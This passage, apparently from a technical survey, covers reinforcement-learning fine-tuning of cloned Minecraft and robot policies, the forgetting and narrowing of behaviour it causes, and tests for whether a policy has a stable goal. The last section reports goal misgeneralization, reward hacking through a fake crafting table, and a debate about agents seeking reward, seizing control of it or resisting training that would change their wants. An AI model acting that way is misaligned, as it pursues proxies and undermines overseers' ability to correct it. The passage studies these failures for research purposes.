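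Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, ran tests of this kind outside Minecraft. They distinguish between early situations in a task, which an agent meets from the start of training, and later ones, which it reaches only after improving. Practising the early situations can damage the agent's behaviour in the later ones, and the agent gets no feedback about the damage until it reaches them.

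One of their experiments used NetHack, a game of exploring dungeons. The base policy was a clone of AutoAscend, a hand-written program that plays the game well. The clone scored about 5,000 points but rarely left the first level. Ordinary reward fine-tuning made it play worse, but fine-tuning with an anchor to the original clone raised the score to more than 10,000.

The researchers tested which skills had survived by starting the agents at the points where AutoAscend had first entered certain deeper levels. One of these levels is a box-pushing puzzle called Sokoban, which earns nothing immediately but unlocks equipment that helps much later. The unanchored agent lost the ability to solve it. The anchor also preserved this skill poorly, because it compared the two policies only in situations the agent currently reached, and early in training the agent never got as far as Sokoban. The agent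 retained the skill better when the researchers regularly trained it to match the clone's choices in recordings of AutoAscend's games, which included the puzzle.

In another experiment, a simulated robot arm had to complete four tasks in a row and already knew how to do the last two. When it learned the first two without any safeguard against forgetting, it forgot the last two and ended up no better than an arm trained from scratch. An arm that kept rehearsing its old skills completed all four tasks in 80 per cent of attempts. When the arm without the safeguard eventually relearned one of the forgotten tasks, it gave the original movements a lower probability than before, which suggests that it had found a different solution rather than recovering the old one.

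These experiments make Baker and colleagues' explanation more credible, but none of them used a policy cloned from many people's demonstrations. They show how fine-tuning can erase skills, and we can only infer that it might erase differences between demonstrators in the same way.

VPT's anchor, like the one that struggled with Sokoban, appears to compare the policies during the agent's own play. It probably worked better in Minecraft because each step toward the pickaxe starts from a situation the agent has already reached. An agent at a new crafting table has some inherited tendency to make a wooden pickaxe, and the anchor can preserve that tendency until the reward starts to reinforce it. The anchor does not protect skills for situations the agent never reaches. Anchoring to a weak clone can also hold training back, as Han and colleagues found in StarCraft, which may be why letting VPT's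 anchor weaken helped.

### Narrowing before the first reward

The most successful run had already lost some variety before reward fine-tuning began. Baker and colleagues produced the early-game clone by searching for videos with phrases such as "new world" and "let's play episode 1", then continuing to clone on those alone. The resulting policy collected 4.3 times as many logs as the base policy and made 6.1 times as many planks and 2.5 times as many crafting tables. The researchers saw that existing behaviours had been refined but found no new ones.

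This step shifted the mixture of demonstrators toward players in their first minutes in a new world. It used no reward, so any comparison between the original base policy and the final diamond-seeking policy partly reflects this choice of videos.

The researchers also tried a more specialised starting point, a policy cloned from about 420 hours of play in which contractors had ten minutes to build a basic house. This clone made 213 times as many crafting tables as the base policy, or about 40 an hour, which is seven times the contractors' rate in ordinary play. It also made wooden and stone tools, which the early-game clone never did.

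In a preliminary comparison, the house-building clone improved faster at first under reward fine-tuning. But after 800,000 episodes the early-game clone overtook it and began to show signs of smelting iron, so the researchers chose the early-game clone for the main experiment. One plausible reason is that contractors building a house from wood, sand and dirt don't need to smelt iron, while some people recording their first day in a new world do. If so, reward fine-tuning benefited from a skill that the early-game clone had kept but never visibly used. The comparison used one run of each kind and slightly different settings from the main experiment, so it isn't conclusive.

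### Minecraft agents since VPT

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced the third version of an agent called Dreamer, which learned to collect diamonds through reinforcement learning without copying anyone. Every Dreamer agent trained on Minecraft found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. But Dreamer 3 had simpler controls. It could make an item with a single command, whereas VPT had to drag materials around a menu with the mouse. Dreamer's success therefore does not show that VPT could have done without human recordings.

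Its successor, Dreamer 4, went back to human data. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on about 2,500 hours of the contractors' recordings from the VPT project, with no practice in the real game. A network first learned to predict how the video would continue after each action, so it could serve as a rough simulation of Minecraft. The researchers then trained a policy to copy the contractors on 20 tasks and improved it with reinforcement learning inside the simulation. Dreamer 4 thus still clones first and trains on reward afterwards, and it also has an anchor to the cloned policy.

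The anchor computes the divergence in the opposite order from VPT's, with the new policy first. Hafner and colleagues chose this order to keep the policy within reasonable behaviour. It strongly penalises actions that the contractors would rarely take, but penalises the policy much less for dropping some of the things they did. The agent's behaviour can therefore stay human-like but become less varied.

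Other parts of the design may reduce forgetting. Reinforcement learning changes only the small final part of the network that chooses actions and a part that estimates future reward, so it can't overwrite what the rest of the network has learned. Each practice session also starts from a moment in the human recordings, so the policy can practise late stages of the game before it can reach them by itself, which VPT could not do. Hafner and colleagues give other reasons for these choices, mainly less computation and more varied data, and did not test whether they reduce forgetting.

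Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90 per cent of its 1,000 hour-long test games, made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent, and found diamonds in 0.7 per cent. Reinforcement learning helped most with the hardest items. The paper reports that Dreamer 4 substantially outperforms VPT, based on a comparison with VPT's early-game clone before any training on reward. The reward-trained VPT found diamonds in almost 20 per cent of its ten-minute episodes, after more practice in the real game than would be feasible for most robots. Dreamer 4 also followed a fixed list of tasks during its tests, so the policy did not have to choose its own route to the diamond.

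More recent agents combine the same methods in different ways. *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to many Minecraft tasks after large-scale pretraining, using VPT's human-like controls. *GROW* (2026) develops a version of GRPO for agents built on vision-language models and observes that most existing approaches still depend heavily on imitation. It traces part of this work back to VPT through STEVE-1, which added written instructions. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (October 2026) likewise finds that existing Minecraft agents rely on some combination of expert demonstrations and hand-designed rewards. One of its examples, Pan-4B, reverses the usual order by applying reinforcement learning to 500,000 hours of internet video before training further on 2,000 hours of recorded expert actions. The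 paper's own agent follows a plan given as generated video and learns from whatever it achieves along the way.

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning therefore both remain common in Minecraft research, though few of these agents are trained for a single goal as VPT was. Rewarding many tasks can help a policy keep skills that don't contribute to making a diamond pickaxe, but only if the rewarded tasks include those skills.

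## Robot models: what happens to the variety of movements

A robot can often grasp a cup in several ways and earn the same reward for each. Robot models therefore test narrowing more directly than Minecraft, where VPT received no reward for most of what players do. Robot models also start with a lot of variety. *RL Token* (2026) reports that large VLAs learn from tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations.

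### Training on success and failure

*Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) uses a typical set-up in which an episode ends when the robot completes the task or runs out of time, and the robot receives a reward of 1 or 0 only at the end.

Two common algorithms for learning from this reward are GRPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO). GRPO scores attempt $i$, with reward $R_i$, against a group of attempts from the same starting position:

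$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

If two attempts out of eight succeed, each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If six succeed, each success scores +0.58. PPO instead trains a second network to estimate the reward still to come, and scores actions by whether the outcome was better than this estimate.

Both algorithms limit how far one round of training can move the policy. With the usual limit of 0.2, making a successful action more likely no longer improves the training objective once the action is 1.2 times as likely as when the robot collected the attempts. This restrains the policy much less than a KL anchor does, because each new batch resets the probabilities used for comparison. After twenty rounds, the action could be 38 times as likely as under the base policy.

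To apply the limit, the algorithm needs the probability of each action. A VLA that generates discrete tokens outputs these probabilities, but flow and diffusion policies, which turn random noise into movements, do not. One such model, π0.6, produces 50 actions at a time, enough to control the robot for one second. In a flow policy, the starting noise determines the whole result, and the probability of a particular movement is hard to compute.

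Yardımcı and Çoğurcu (2026), in *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning*, use a common solution, which adds a little fresh noise at every step. Each step then follows a Gaussian distribution, and the log-probability of the whole sequence is a simple sum:

$$\log p(x_1, \dots, x_K \mid x_0, s) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \log \mathcal{N}\big(x_{k+1};\ \mu_\theta(x_k, s),\ \sigma^2\big).$$

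Here $x_0$ is the starting noise, $x_K$ the finished movement, $\mu_\theta$ the average result of the next step, and $\sigma$ the size of the added noise. The added noise also makes the robot try slightly different movements, some of which earn more reward than others. A Gaussian policy can learn how much to vary in each situation, but the standard method for flow policies uses one value of $\sigma$ everywhere. How varied a flow policy looks during training therefore depends partly on the $\sigma$ its engineers chose.

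### Turning reward into an instruction

*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, RECAP, that does not need these probabilities. The π in the title is part of the model's name, as in other models from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, and does not stand for a policy. In RECAP, the robot attempts a task, each attempt is labeled a success or a failure, and an expert may take over to correct a mistake. A value network learns from all the data to predict how many steps remain until success. The VLA then learns to imitate all the attempts, good and bad, with an extra input that marks whether each action had a high advantage, meaning that it led to faster progress than the value network predicted.

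Suppose the value network predicts that a robot needs another 400 steps to finish assembling a box. Fifty steps later, it predicts 300 more. The robot has made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50, so its advantage is +50 steps. If the robot had dropped the box and the network now predicted 600 more steps, the advantage would be −250 steps.

Once training is complete, engineers set the extra input to "good". The policy this produces can be written as

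$$\hat\pi(a \mid o) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o) \left( \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid \text{good}, o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)} \right)^{w},$$

where $o$ is the current observation, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ describes the behaviour in the collected data, and $w$ sets how strongly the policy favours good actions. With $w = 1$, it simply imitates the actions marked as good.

The formula affects variety much as a KL anchor does. Suppose a robot takes a cup by the handle in 70 per cent of the data and by the rim in 30 per cent. If 60 per cent of both kinds of grasp are marked as good, these proportions stay the same for any $w$. If 60 per cent of the handle grasps but only 30 per cent of the rim grasps are marked as good, the handle's share rises to 82 per cent at $w = 1$ and to 90 per cent at $w = 2$.

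However, if two grasps succeed equally often, the slower one will be marked as good less often, because the value network measures time. The standard can also be demanding. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of 96 robots that uses an adapted version of RECAP for comparison, marks only the top 30 per cent of moments as good.

RECAP more than doubled the rate at which robots completed some of the hardest tasks, and roughly halved the failure rate. The resulting model, π\*0.6, made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption, and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. These results measure speed and reliability. They don't measure how many ways of folding a shirt the policy kept. The experts' corrections also gave the policy new demonstrations to copy, so reward may not explain all of the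 improvement.

### More alike overall, more varied when successful

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured variety directly in *Many Ways to Succeed*. They used PPO with added noise to fine-tune two earlier Physical Intelligence models, π0 and π0.5, on picking up an object and putting it on a plate in the ManiSkill3 simulator. At several points in training, they had the robot repeat the task under matched conditions and compared the attempts.

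During fine-tuning, the success rate rose from 41 to 75 per cent for π0 and from 52 to 77 per cent for π0.5. For both models, the attempts overall became more similar to one another, but the successful attempts became less similar.

To compare two attempts, the researchers took the features that the VLA computes internally from what it observes at each decision, and averaged them into one vector per decision. An attempt then becomes a sequence of vectors. Comparing the sequences position by position would make the same movement look different at another speed, so the researchers used a global alignment kernel, which allows for differences in timing. If $k(i,j)$ is the similarity between moment $i$ of one attempt and moment $j$ of the other, on a scale from 0 to 1, the kernel builds up a score by

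$$G(i,j) = k(i,j)\,\big[\,G(i-1,j) + G(i,j-1) + G(i-1,j-1)\,\big].$$

The three terms correspond to advancing the first attempt, the second, or both by one moment. The final score is therefore a sum over every way of matching the two attempts in order. Dividing it by the geometric mean of the two attempts' scores against themselves gives 1 for identical attempts.

For example, suppose two attempts have two moments each. They begin identically, their second moments have a similarity of 0.6, and each beginning has a similarity of 0.8 to each ending. Their score is $1 \times 0.6 \times (1 + 0.8 + 0.8) = 1.56$. Each attempt scores 2.6 against itself, so the final similarity is 0.6.

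Li and colleagues also used two measures based on repeated sampling. They sampled up to 256 attempts from both the base and fine-tuned versions of π0 at each of 32 combinations of task and starting position. One measure, Pass@K, is the probability that at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds. The fine-tuned policy did much better when $K$ was small, but the gap narrowed as $K$ grew. A policy that succeeds only 5 per cent of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts, so a high Pass@256 shows that a policy can succeed but not that it does so reliably. The result fits the account that reward makes rare successes common.

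Coverage@K measures the range of a policy's successes. The researchers used all the successes from the base policy's 256 attempts as a reference set, then estimated how much of that set a policy's successes matched within $K$ attempts. The fine-tuned policy covered much more of the set at small $K$ and needed far fewer attempts to match the base policy's coverage.

Attempts can become more alike overall while successes become more varied. Suppose a robot can approach an object from the left or the right, and the base policy is bad at one of these approaches.

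| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts from the left and right | 50% and 50% | 60% and 40% |
| Success rate from the left and right | 75% and 7% | 75% and 75% |
| Overall success rate | 41% | 75% |
| Chance that two attempts use the same side | 50% | 52% |
| Chance that two successes use the same side | 84% | 52% |

Fine-tuning with reward has made the choice of side slightly less varied, but the policy can now succeed from the side it neglected, so that side appears among the successes. The policy has not discovered any new approach. Failures can also make a base policy look more varied than it is, because there are many ways to miss an object. When training removes the failures, attempts become more similar even if the robot keeps every useful way of reaching the object.

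### How far to trust the measurement

The higher success rate may explain much of the coverage result. In eight attempts, a policy with a 41 per cent success rate succeeds about three times, and one with a 75 per cent rate succeeds six times. If the reference set contained ten equally common kinds of success, three random successes would cover 2.7 of them on average and six would cover 4.7. The second policy would therefore have higher coverage even if its successes were no more varied. Comparing equal numbers of successes would remove this advantage. The objection does not affect the finding that successes became less similar, because average similarity does not automatically fall as the number of successes rises.

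The reference set for Coverage@K consists of the base policy's own successes, so the metric cannot count new ways of completing the task. It is still a reasonable measure of how much inherited variety survives, though it misses any way of succeeding that the base policy never used in its 256 attempts.

The features are a more serious problem because they come from the model being tested and describe what it observes rather than how the arm moves. Two different grasps might therefore have almost the same features. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on these features to capture meaningful differences in behaviour, but they do not say whether they froze the network that computes them. If fine-tuning changed that network, the similarities before and after training are not strictly comparable. A general change of scale could not make one kind of similarity rise while the other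 fell, but training might have made the network especially sensitive to differences between successful attempts. Repeating the comparison with a separate, frozen network would settle this.

Li and colleagues also do not say whether people or a motion planner (a program that computes a path for the arm) produced the ManiSkill3 demonstrations. If a planner did, the different ways of succeeding came from the planner and from imperfect cloning, so we can learn little from the experiment about differences between people.

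### Two reports of collapse

Kong, Qing and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *ExToken*. They used GRPO to fine-tune the VLA OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Object, a set of ten simulated tasks. Their policy started from a single demonstration trajectory, as did SimpleVLA-RL, an earlier system described in the survey by Zhang and colleagues. Kong and colleagues used a separate video network to measure the similarity between attempts, and found that it rose steadily during training while success levelled off early. They call this action mode collapse.

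To test whether repetition was slowing the training, they collected 1,024 attempts per round and kept only the 512 most varied. Training on these worked about as well as training on all 1,024 and much better than on 512 ordinary attempts. This is good evidence that near-duplicates add little, but weaker evidence that the policy needs several ways to succeed. Selecting varied attempts may also have kept a more useful mix of successes and failures, which GRPO needs to learn.

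Yardımcı and Çoğurcu studied the loss of whole tasks. They used PPO to train SmolVLA, a small flow-based VLA, on seven LIBERO tasks at once and compared three ways of setting the added noise. They counted a task as collapsed if its success rate, averaged over the last five tests, was less than half what it had been before fine-tuning.

| Noise during training | Average success in each of three runs | Collapsed tasks in each run, out of seven |
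|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.25 | 32%, 47%, 51% | 4, 1, 0 |
| Learned by a small network | 32%, 17%, 26% | 4, 6, 5 |
| Adjusted to the situation | 59%, 56%, 59% | 0, 0, 0 |

The cloned policy had started at 65 per cent, so reward fine-tuning made every run worse on average. In one run with fixed noise, performance suffered a lasting collapse on six tasks and improved on the seventh. The researchers consider this consistent with interference between tasks, though they did not test for it. A policy that stops succeeding at a task may never receive the reward it needs to relearn it. The collapse resembles the forgetting in VPT and NetHack more than the loss of equally good ways of doing one task.

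### Why the results differ

| | Li and colleagues | Kong and colleagues | Yardımcı and Çoğurcu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | PPO | GRPO | PPO |
| Policy | π0 and π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT | SmolVLA |
| Tasks | Putting objects on a plate | LIBERO-Object | Seven longer LIBERO tasks at once |
| Measure | Similarity in the model's own features, for all attempts and for successes | Similarity in a separate network's features, for all attempts | Success rate on each task |

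Much of the apparent disagreement between Li and colleagues and Kong and colleagues comes from the choice of measure. Both found that attempts became more similar overall. Kong and colleagues did not report successful attempts separately, so their result doesn't show whether those became more or less varied. It also doesn't establish collapse in the strict sense, where only one way of succeeding is left.

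The starting data may matter too. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes the LIBERO demonstrations as human. But a policy trained on only one demonstration has not inherited differences between people, so reward fine-tuning cannot have removed them. π0 and π0.5 learned from far more varied data before the final stage of cloning.

We can't tell how much the algorithm contributed, because the two studies also used different policies, tasks and features. Dang and colleagues proved that GRPO is biased toward successes that are already common. This bias could have contributed to Kong and colleagues' result, but no experiment here compares GRPO and PPO from the same base policy.

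The evidence about noise is better, because Yardımcı and Çoğurcu changed only how they set it. The noise that protected the tasks averaged between 0.235 and 0.244 where they logged it, close to the fixed value of 0.25, so the benefit probably came from where and when the policy explored. Simply adding noise did not help π0.5 in Li and colleagues' experiments, where raising it to 0.7 lowered average success under unfamiliar conditions from 71.1 to 70.1 per cent.

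### Rewarding variety only when the robot succeeds

Li and colleagues' proposed method, DRIVE, gives a small bonus to successful attempts that differ from others in the same group. They score each attempt as 1 minus its average similarity to the rest, then rescale the scores so that the most unusual success gets the full bonus and the most ordinary gets none. Failures get no bonus, because otherwise the robot could earn reward by dropping objects in unusual ways. Without this condition, success was lower late in training.

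| Average success rate | Ordinary fine-tuning | DRIVE |
|---|---|---|
| π0, familiar conditions | 66.6% | 69.3% |
| π0, unfamiliar conditions | 48.1% | 53.4% |
| π0.5, familiar conditions | 85.9% | 88.2% |
| π0.5, unfamiliar conditions | 71.1% | 73.1% |

These averages cover three sets of simulated tasks. On ManiSkill3, DRIVE also kept π0.5's successes more varied than ordinary fine-tuning did. A KL anchor to the base policy helped π0.5 less, giving 87.1 per cent under familiar conditions and 71.4 per cent under unfamiliar ones.

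The researchers also tested two tasks, ringing a bell and pressing a stapler, on a real two-armed robot. With added objects, a different tabletop or different lighting, the success rate rose from 64.1 per cent (77 of 120 attempts) to 73.3 per cent (88 of 120). The difference is about one and a half standard errors, so it could still be due to chance.

Li and colleagues argue that the bonus does not change which policies are best, using a theorem about extra rewards that cancel out over an episode. But DRIVE's bonus encourages variety by giving an unusual success a larger total reward, so it does not cancel out. With a maximum bonus of 0.1, an unusual method that works 92 per cent of the time can earn about 1.01 on average, while a common method that works 99 per cent of the time earns 0.99 without a bonus. Engineers may accept a lower success rate for a robot that will work in unfamiliar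 conditions, but they cannot rely on the theorem to rule it out.

### Labelling ways of acting

Kong and colleagues use the demonstrations to preserve variety. A video network sorts the recordings into six groups, and each group gets a label called an exploration token. The policy learns to imitate each recording when given its group's token, much as AlphaStar learned to follow a strategy statistic $z$. Drawing different tokens during reward fine-tuning makes the robot try different kinds of movement.

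In the complete method, a second network learns from reward which token suits each starting scene. This raised average success on the four LIBERO task sets from 96.8 to 98.2 per cent, and on the longest tasks from 95.2 to 97.8 per cent. The advantage was larger with half as many attempts per round, at 93.4 per cent success with tokens and 90.3 without. On four real-robot tasks, including folding clothes and pouring water, the method beat a version of RECAP by an average of 6.25 percentage points under the original conditions, with 20 attempts per test.

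The tokens don't necessarily correspond to different people's habits. One group of clothes-folding recordings showed demonstrators straightening a badly placed garment before folding it, which anyone might do in that situation. Another showed them smoothing the garment afterwards, which looks more like a personal habit. The method also keeps more variety during training than in use, because the trained second network always picks the token it rates highest for the starting scene.

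### Adjusting noise to the situation

The controller that prevented task collapse in Yardımcı and Çoğurcu's experiment adjusts noise according to whether the robot's observations look unfamiliar and whether the value estimates are uncertain or suggest that the robot is doing badly. Noise is lowest (0.12) when the situation is familiar and the robot seems to be doing well, and highest (0.42) when neither is true. The robot therefore experiments less with movements that already work. In two runs with the necessary logs, the three hardest tasks received about one and a half times as much noise as the three easiest, although the controller had no information about which task the robot was performing.

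With only three runs per method, the difference between the controller and fixed noise could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.4$). On eight tasks from other benchmarks, the controller showed no clear benefit under the researchers' stricter test and did worse on two of them. It also didn't make the robot better at its tasks overall, so the experiment shows at most that a policy can keep changing without losing what it could already do.

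### Starting with a wider base policy

Wagenmaker and colleagues try to prevent the loss before reward fine-tuning begins. They say that a policy covers its demonstrator's actions if, for some positive $\gamma$,

$$\pi(a \mid s) \geq \gamma\, \pi_{\text{demo}}(a \mid s)$$

in every situation $s$ and for every action $a$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the policy may need ten times as many attempts as the demonstrator to try a given action. If no positive $\gamma$ works, the policy never tries some of the demonstrator's actions, and reward cannot reinforce them.

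Ordinary cloning can fail this test because it treats the recordings as a complete account of what the demonstrator does. Suppose a person lifts a cup by the rim 10 per cent of the time. In five recordings, there is a 59 per cent chance that the rim grasp never appears. A clone that matches the recorded frequencies would then give it a probability of zero. Posterior behavioural cloning uses a different estimate:

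$$\pi_{\text{post}}(a \mid s) = \frac{T(s,a) + 1}{T(s) + A},$$

where $T(s,a)$ is the number of times the action appears in that situation, $T(s)$ the number of recordings of the situation, and $A$ the number of possible actions. With five handle grasps and two possible grasps, the rim gets a probability of one in seven. With 1,000 recordings, 100 of them showing the rim, it gets 10.1 per cent, almost exactly its recorded share. The extra variety therefore appears mainly where the demonstrations leave room for doubt. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that a suitable blend of this estimate and the ordinary clone guarantees coverage, and that its expected reward has the same worst-case guarantee as ordinary cloning, up to a constant factor.

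Real robot movements vary continuously, so the researchers use an approximation. They train several networks on different random samples of the demonstrations and add noise to the recorded movements where the networks disagree. They then train a diffusion policy on the altered data.

In one test on three simulated tasks with human demonstrations, each policy made 1,000 attempts, and a network learned from the results how to rate actions. The robot then sampled several actions at a time and carried out the one with the highest rating.

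| Task | Ordinary cloning | Same noise everywhere | Posterior cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 59.4% | 61.5% | 74.2% |
| Can | 70.3% | 77.9% | 75.0% |
| Square | 44.8% | 48.1% | 52.4% |

Posterior cloning beat ordinary cloning on all three tasks, but spreading the noise evenly worked slightly better on one. With 2,000 attempts, posterior cloning had the highest average on all three. This supports the idea that a base policy's variety affects how much it can gain from reward. However, adding noise to a recorded handle grasp mostly produces slightly different handle grasps, so if the demonstrations contain no rim grasp, the practical method is much less likely to produce one than the formula suggests.

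### A movement the demonstrations did not contain

None of these remedies shows that reward can produce a way of acting that was missing from the demonstrations. SimpleVLA-RL reports a possible example, which its developers named "pushcut". The demonstrations showed a robot grasping an object, carrying it and setting it down in the right place. After training on a reward of 1 or 0, the policy had learned to push the object there instead. The reward depended only on the outcome, so pushing the object into place could receive the same reward as grasping and carrying it.

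The base policy may still have been able to push the object into place. A cloned robot that misjudges a grasp will sometimes knock the object, and occasionally the object will slide to the right place. Reinforcement learning could then make this accident reliable, without having to find an entirely new sequence of movements. To test this, researchers could sample the base policy thousands of times and count how often it pushed the object successfully. They would also need to check how often the trained policy still grasped the object, since pushing, which the demonstrators never showed, could have completely replaced the grasping they demonstrated.

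## When a trained policy counts as having a stable goal

To find out whether a trained policy has a stable goal, researchers have to change its circumstances, starting point or usual route and see whether it still brings about the same outcome. A policy can find a new route to the rewarded outcome during training and still be rigid afterwards. For example, a robot whose demonstrators always carried an object may learn during training to push it into place. After training, it may always push, and fail where pushing doesn't work.

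### Reward, outcome and represented goal

The word "goal" can mean the reward used in training, an outcome the trained policy reliably produces, or something represented inside the network.

The reward is part of the training program. The diamond-seeking version of VPT, for example, received only the game screen as input, not the points it earned. The reliable outcome is what the policy keeps producing after training, which anyone can observe by running it. A represented goal is activity inside the network that stands for an outcome and influences which actions the policy takes to reach it.

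*Two notions of a goal*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly distinguishes success metrics, which shape a learner, from target states, which the learner acts to reach. After training, a policy still chooses actions, but a success metric no longer shapes it.

A policy can reliably produce an outcome without representing it. A Minecraft policy that attacks whenever a tree trunk fills the middle of the screen will collect plenty of logs, even if nothing in the network represents having logs.

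### The argument from reward to goal

It is tempting to infer a policy's goal directly from its reward. Spelled out, the inference runs as follows:

1. Reward fine-tuning makes behaviour that earned reward more likely.
2. With enough training, the policy earns a high reward in the situations it trains on.
3. Those situations vary too much for any fixed routine, so the policy must be adjusting its actions to bring about whatever earns the reward.
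4. It will go on bringing about the same thing in new situations.
5. Its goal is therefore the rewarded outcome, or even reward itself.

The claim that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely simply describes the policy gradient. The claim that training leads to a high reward can be tested, and VPT's results are mixed, since even the best version rarely made a diamond pickaxe. The claim about varied situations is harder to judge. Every Minecraft episode starts in a new world, so a fixed sequence of key presses would fail, but a chain of short routines, each triggered by what is on the screen, might succeed. For example, the policy might attack a trunk, open the inventory when it has enough logs, and then make a table.

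Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that policy-gradient training does not generally produce reward optimizers, which he defines as agents that reliably prefer getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. He reasons that reward only makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. When a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, its network is probably processing rubbish and bins at the time, so training strengthens its tendencies to recognise rubbish, pick it up and put it away. Training strengthens a tendency to seek reward only if that tendency already existed and contributed to the action.

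Turner also answers the argument that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the only red object in training marks the place where an agent earns its reward, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Some theorems guarantee that a learner ends up with the policy that earns the most reward, but Turner points out that they require it to explore far more than any real agent would.

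Several readers disagreed. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that a system that understands the world well would earn more reward by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so he would usually expect training to favour reward-seeking over time. He doubted that limited exploration could prevent this unless reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice. Steve Byrnes answered that the two usually go together in the first examples an agent encounters, so it may come to want either. If it wants to complete tasks and understands how training would change it, it may avoid experiences that would make it want reward. Lukas Finnveden found this plausible if reward and task completion differ only in extreme cases, such as an agent seizing control of its own reward, but less plausible if small mismatches are common.

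Whether reward is the optimization target also depends on the type of algorithm. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question about Turner's essay, cites the writer gwern's argument that it is for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Turner later added a note limiting his claim to policy-gradient methods that do not use a model of the world, so it does not cover agents that plan by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward.

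Much of this dispute concerns agents that understand their own training. VPT learned from game videos and never sees its reward, so it can hardly pursue reward as such. In an example that Dharna and colleagues describe, a policy that clicks for a fake crafting table earns reward without completing the task. A reward optimizer would do this, but training would strengthen the clicking like any other rewarded routine, whether or not the network represented reward. For a policy like VPT, it is more useful to ask whether it still pursues anything that accompanies reward when its usual route fails, and if so, what.

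### Tests that separate a goal from a routine

Four kinds of change can help to answer this question.

| Change | Expected if the policy pursues the outcome | Expected if it follows a routine |
|---|---|---|
| Block the usual route: turn a cup's handle to the wall | Takes the cup by the rim | Keeps reaching for the handle |
| Offer a shortcut: start a Minecraft episode with logs in the inventory | Starts crafting | Goes to chop a tree first |
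| Move the target: shift the cup while the arm is reaching | Reaches for the new position | Closes the gripper where the cup was |
| Put two cues in conflict: move a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level | Goes to the coin | Runs to the right |

The conflict test shows only which outcome the policy does not pursue. A policy that runs to the right could be following a routine or pursuing a different goal, such as reaching the end of the level. Other tests have to show whether it pursues that goal flexibly.

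A policy can also fail a test because it lacks a skill. A robot that has never learned to grasp a cup by the rim will fail to lift one whose handle faces the wall, whatever its goal is. Testing the rim grasp separately would reveal this. A policy without a stable goal can also pass, because its routine may happen to work in the changed situation. And since most of these policies choose actions partly at random, a single attempt is very weak evidence.

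### Coins and mazes

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) built the standard examples of the conflict test. They trained agents with PPO on simple video games that generate a new level for each episode. In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level.

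The researchers then placed the coin at random. The agents still got past the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. This is goal misgeneralization, where an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in situations unlike those it was trained in. In a capability failure, the agent would instead die or get stuck.

An agent that ignores coins will still bump into some of them, so a test for coin-seeking needs a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels with randomly placed coins, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small advantage came from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent ran past the coin and kept jumping at the right-hand end.

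Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in mazes. An agent trained with cheese always in the top right corner later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Another agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 cases, following colour over shape. In a third game, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, and when they became plentiful, the agent tended to collect all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

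The maze agent is more plausibly described as having a goal than the CoinRun agent. The CoinRun agent's behavior fits a simple rule, "keep moving right", which needs no destination, and further tests by Langosco and colleagues supported that description over "move to the wall at the end". The maze agent had to vary its route to reach the same place, because getting to the top right corner of an unfamiliar maze often requires moving away from it first.

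CoinRun also shows why a representation inside the network may not be the policy's goal. The researchers found that, instead of the coin, the part of the agent that estimated future reward had learned to value a location, while the part that chose actions had learned to move in a particular direction.

More varied training can prevent this. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels made the CoinRun agents much more likely to pursue it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last 20 per cent of each training level, and their agent could find coins anywhere. The maze agent needed more variety, since it kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region. The amount of variety needed seems to depend on the task.

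*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why rare training levels that separate the right goal from a wrong one may not be enough to teach the right one. Suppose a policy that always follows the wrong goal loses nothing in 99 per cent of training levels and at most 1 point in each of the rest. Its average return is then within 0.01 points of the best possible. If training stops anywhere within that margin, the reward does not guarantee that the policy has learned the right goal. Now suppose 90 per cent of the levels it meets after training separate the two goals, and it loses more than 0.8 points in each by following the wrong one. It then loses more than 0.72 points on average. The theorem establishes only that such a policy can exist, so it is compatible with the large improvement that Langosco and colleagues got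 when 2 per cent of training levels separated the goals.

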